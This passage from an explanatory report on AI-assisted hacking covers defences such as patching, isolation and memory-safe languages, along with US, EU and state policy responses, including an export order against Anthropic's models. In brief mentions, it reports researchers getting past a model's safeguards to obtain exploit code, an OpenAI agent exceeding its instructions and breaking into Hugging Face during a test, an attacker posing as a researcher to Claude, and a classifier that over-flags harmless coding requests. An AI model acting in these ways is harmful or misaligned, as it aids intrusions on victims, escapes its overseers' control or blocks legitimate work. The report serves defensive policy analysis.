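Automatic updates are the most useful of these for ordinary people, because they remove the stage where fixes are delayed longest. A kernel update usually takes effect only after a restart, so a server can stay vulnerable after the fix is installed if nobody restarts it. Updates don't protect against zero-days. They also sometimes break things, so hospitals and factories often test them first, which leaves their systems exposed for longer.

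Shutting down unneeded services and requiring a second step at login can keep an attacker from getting the initial access that a local exploit requires. Both measures are cheap, and several of BabidiGhost's targets kept his agent out with precautions no more advanced than these.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. A kernel exploit defeats this on the machine itself, but least privilege still limits the damage if the machine holds no passwords for other systems and little data worth stealing. Administrators can also switch off parts of the kernel that ordinary accounts don't need, which leaves fewer flaws within reach. This approach has limits, since the agents in OpenAI's test still produced root exploits on the hardened kernelCTF system.

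Isolation limits what an attacker gains from root access. Many companies run programs in containers, which separate programs but share one kernel, so a kernel exploit in one container can endanger all of them. Virtual machines avoid this because each has its own kernel. OpenAI recommends Firecracker, which runs each job in a small virtual machine, and gVisor, which handles many of a program's requests itself so that fewer reach the real kernel.

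These tools also have flaws. Anthropic's published list includes a high-severity memory error in Firecracker that could affect the machine it runs on, and a flaw in runc, a common program for starting containers. A beginner would then need a second exploit that works with the first. An agent might be able to provide one, but each extra step adds a chance of failure.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of the mistakes that let a program write outside its own memory. About 70% of the catalogued flaws that Anthropic had published by November were memory errors, although its researchers had deliberately looked for that kind. The rest included faulty login checks and badly verified certificates, which are mistakes a programmer can make in any language. Rewriting existing software in safer languages is slow. The Linux kernel, for example, has more than 40 million lines of code, most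 of them in C, which lacks these protections. In TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead*, an executive at RunSafe Security recommends protections that block some memory attacks in existing programs before a fix arrives. His company sells such protections, but the reasoning is sound for devices whose code nobody will rewrite.

The most useful protections depend on who owns the computer. A company that rents out server space gives every customer an account, which a dishonest customer could use to begin an attack, so it should prioritize isolating each account from the rest of the system. Someone with one laptop benefits more from automatic updates and from not running programs that strangers send.

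## What governments have done and proposed

Most government measures on AI-assisted hacking apply to the companies that develop the models, so an unskilled attacker would notice them only indirectly, when a model refuses a request or a company delays a release or requires identification. In June 2026, however, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its strongest public model from all users for more than two weeks.

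### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic and barred it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban also applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers the same day.

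The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including some much weaker ones. If that is true, the demonstration gave beginners nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but Anthropic was defending its own product when it made the claim.

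Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared the models could end up with military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

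The department relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets it place temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it send a company a letter requiring a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will obtain a product. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department often sends such letters to chip exporters about particular customers. It had never before used one to block access for all foreigners.

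The order's legal basis was doubtful. Fable's users never receive the model, and Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted it 18 days after issuing it.

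More than 80 security executives and experts had also asked for the restrictions to end. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access.

On 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. OpenAI at first limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to do so. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

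In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, work with the government on future releases and disclose malicious activity involving the two models. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

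### Whether nationality is a useful test

Export law lets a government act within hours, without waiting for a new statute. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, because that person could take the knowledge abroad. Foreign attackers are arguably harder to arrest, so denying them access may matter more. Investigators placed two of the known low-skilled or possibly low-skilled attackers in Ethiopia and China.

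Nationality is very weak evidence of what someone intends to do. Under the June order, an American criminal could have kept access to Fable 5 while a foreign engineer who repairs hospital software lost it. The attacker believed to be in Ethiopia used agents that belonged to other people, so checking who owned the accounts might not have stopped him.

The burden would fall on many companies besides Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would make anonymous misuse harder, but so could checking identities without excluding foreigners.

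In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to the lack of a transparent legal process and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, because every model has some weakness of this kind.

### What public testers can and cannot require

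The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, test models by agreement with the developers. Neither can require access to a model before its release or block the release. They can find weaknesses and report them to the developer, as the UK institute did with Fable 5, but the developer decides whether to fix them.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept testing of AI models voluntary. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough in cyber security to fall under the scheme. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they offer the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

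In practice, a company may find it hard to decline to take part. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and any developer that refuses knows what happened to Anthropic. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House completed the framework in August without publishing it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge its terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

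CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November it had been renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Defenders therefore no longer get reports like its assessment of GLM-5.2.

### Binding rules in Europe and the US states

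The EU has stronger powers under its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code lists assistance with large-scale cyberattacks among the risks to assess. The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

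On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the rules do not require developers to check who their users are, beginners would mostly notice better safeguards.

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours.

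Neither law was written for cases like BabidiGhost's. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. BabidiGhost kept giving his agent orders, and his thefts probably cost far less than $1 billion. The definition does cover expert-level help to a person making a biological or chemical weapon, but not similar help to a person hacking.

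### The White House accord

Six technology companies signed a legally non-binding AI accord with Trump in September 2026. The two sides set the first deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process to ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027.

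These controls are mainly a response to agents that exceed their instructions, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. An agent that breaks into a company because a criminal told it to is following its instructions. The accord could still help with such misuse if auditors also examine how well an AI company detects it.

| Measure | Binding? | Date | Likely effect on a non-expert attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
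| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Enforceable since August 2026 | Stronger safeguards on hosted models |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In effect since January 2026 | Little direct effect |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 | Little direct effect |
| US testing scheme | No | Completed in August 2026 | Perhaps a later release with better safeguards |
| White House accord | No | First deadlines in December 2026 | Little, unless audits cover misuse |

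Supporters of binding rules doubt that companies can regulate themselves. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, as saying that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Trump opposes rules that could slow an industry he considers vital to competing with other countries.

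### Bills before Congress

Several bills would give the US government the powers it lacks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three in the table.

| Bill | Who would test the model | Power over its use |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary could block release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release would need approval |
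| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Release would generally depend on following its advice |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No test before release | Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident |

Compulsory testing could catch a weak safeguard before a beginner could exploit it. The main risk is delay, which would also keep the model from defenders. The American AI Security Act limits the review to 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and lets the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. By then, open-weight models could have matched today's best hosted models, if they continue to trail hosted models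 by four to seven months.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Identity checks for everyone

OpenAI and Anthropic already vet the users of their least restricted cyber models. A law could extend identity checks to every hosted model above some level of hacking skill, much as banks must identify their customers. Banned users could then no longer open a new account under another name or switch to a company with looser checks, and many curious beginners would probably give up.

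Criminals could still use stolen accounts, and anyone could still download an open-weight model. The checks would also exclude some honest people, such as volunteers who maintain software under a pseudonym. The checks would do the most good if they applied only to models that can do something open-weight models cannot, and regulators would have to keep updating that threshold as open-weight models improve.

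### Reporting misuse

Each developer sees only what happens on its own service. The attacker in the OALABS case used both Claude and Codex, so Anthropic and OpenAI could each have seen part of his campaign. If developers had to report confirmed attacks to an agency, it could connect the reports and warn victims. The reports would also provide better evidence on how often unskilled attackers fail.

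Current proposals focus on the AI models. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill on reporting models' dangerous capabilities. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports of certain incidents within 15 days, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in such a test.

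The main objection to a reporting duty is that most flagged users may be honest testers, and fear of penalties would encourage companies to report too many of them. Limiting the duty to attacks that a person has confirmed would prevent much of this over-reporting, but the reports would arrive later.

### Limits on open weights

A licence requirement could make developers prove that an open-weight model is safe enough before they publish it, since nobody can recall it afterwards. But the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which might ignore a US rule. American defenders would then lose access to domestic models, while attackers could still use the Chinese ones. A limit on releases would work much better if the United States and China agreed on it.

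The CHINA FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced in October, would ban Chinese open-weight models from US government devices. The ban might protect agencies from flaws in the models, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading one. The EU does not exempt open-weight developers from its duties for the most capable models, but people in Europe can still download a model from a server outside the EU.

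### Protection for honest researchers

In his June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Researchers who look for flaws without the owner's permission may worry that the order covers them. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but researchers can still face private lawsuits or state charges. A legal defence would protect them better, and more people might then report flaws before criminals used them.

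An attacker could also claim to be a researcher, as the OALABS attacker did to Claude. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting only people who promptly report what they find, take no more data than they need and demand no money. A thief could imitate the first two behaviors, but would have trouble justifying an attempt to sell the data.

### Liability for unfixed flaws

Software makers often bear little of the cost when somebody exploits a flaw in their product. Making them pay would give them a reason to fix known flaws sooner, which would help against every attacker, whatever model they used. New EU rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 let individuals claim compensation for some damage from defective software, including damage from missing security updates. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers to fix flaws throughout a product's support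 period.

The usual objection to strict liability for software makers is that no maker can find every flaw, and AI tools now report flaws faster than people can repair them. Strict liability could also drive volunteers away from free software, so the EU's compensation rules exempt free software developed outside commercial activity. The rules cover private data that is destroyed or corrupted but not data that is simply stolen, although many intruders aim to steal data.

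Holding software makers liable would not have helped the insurer that BabidiGhost robbed, because the insurer had not installed an existing fix. To reduce such break-ins, a law would have to make organisations responsible for updating the software they run.
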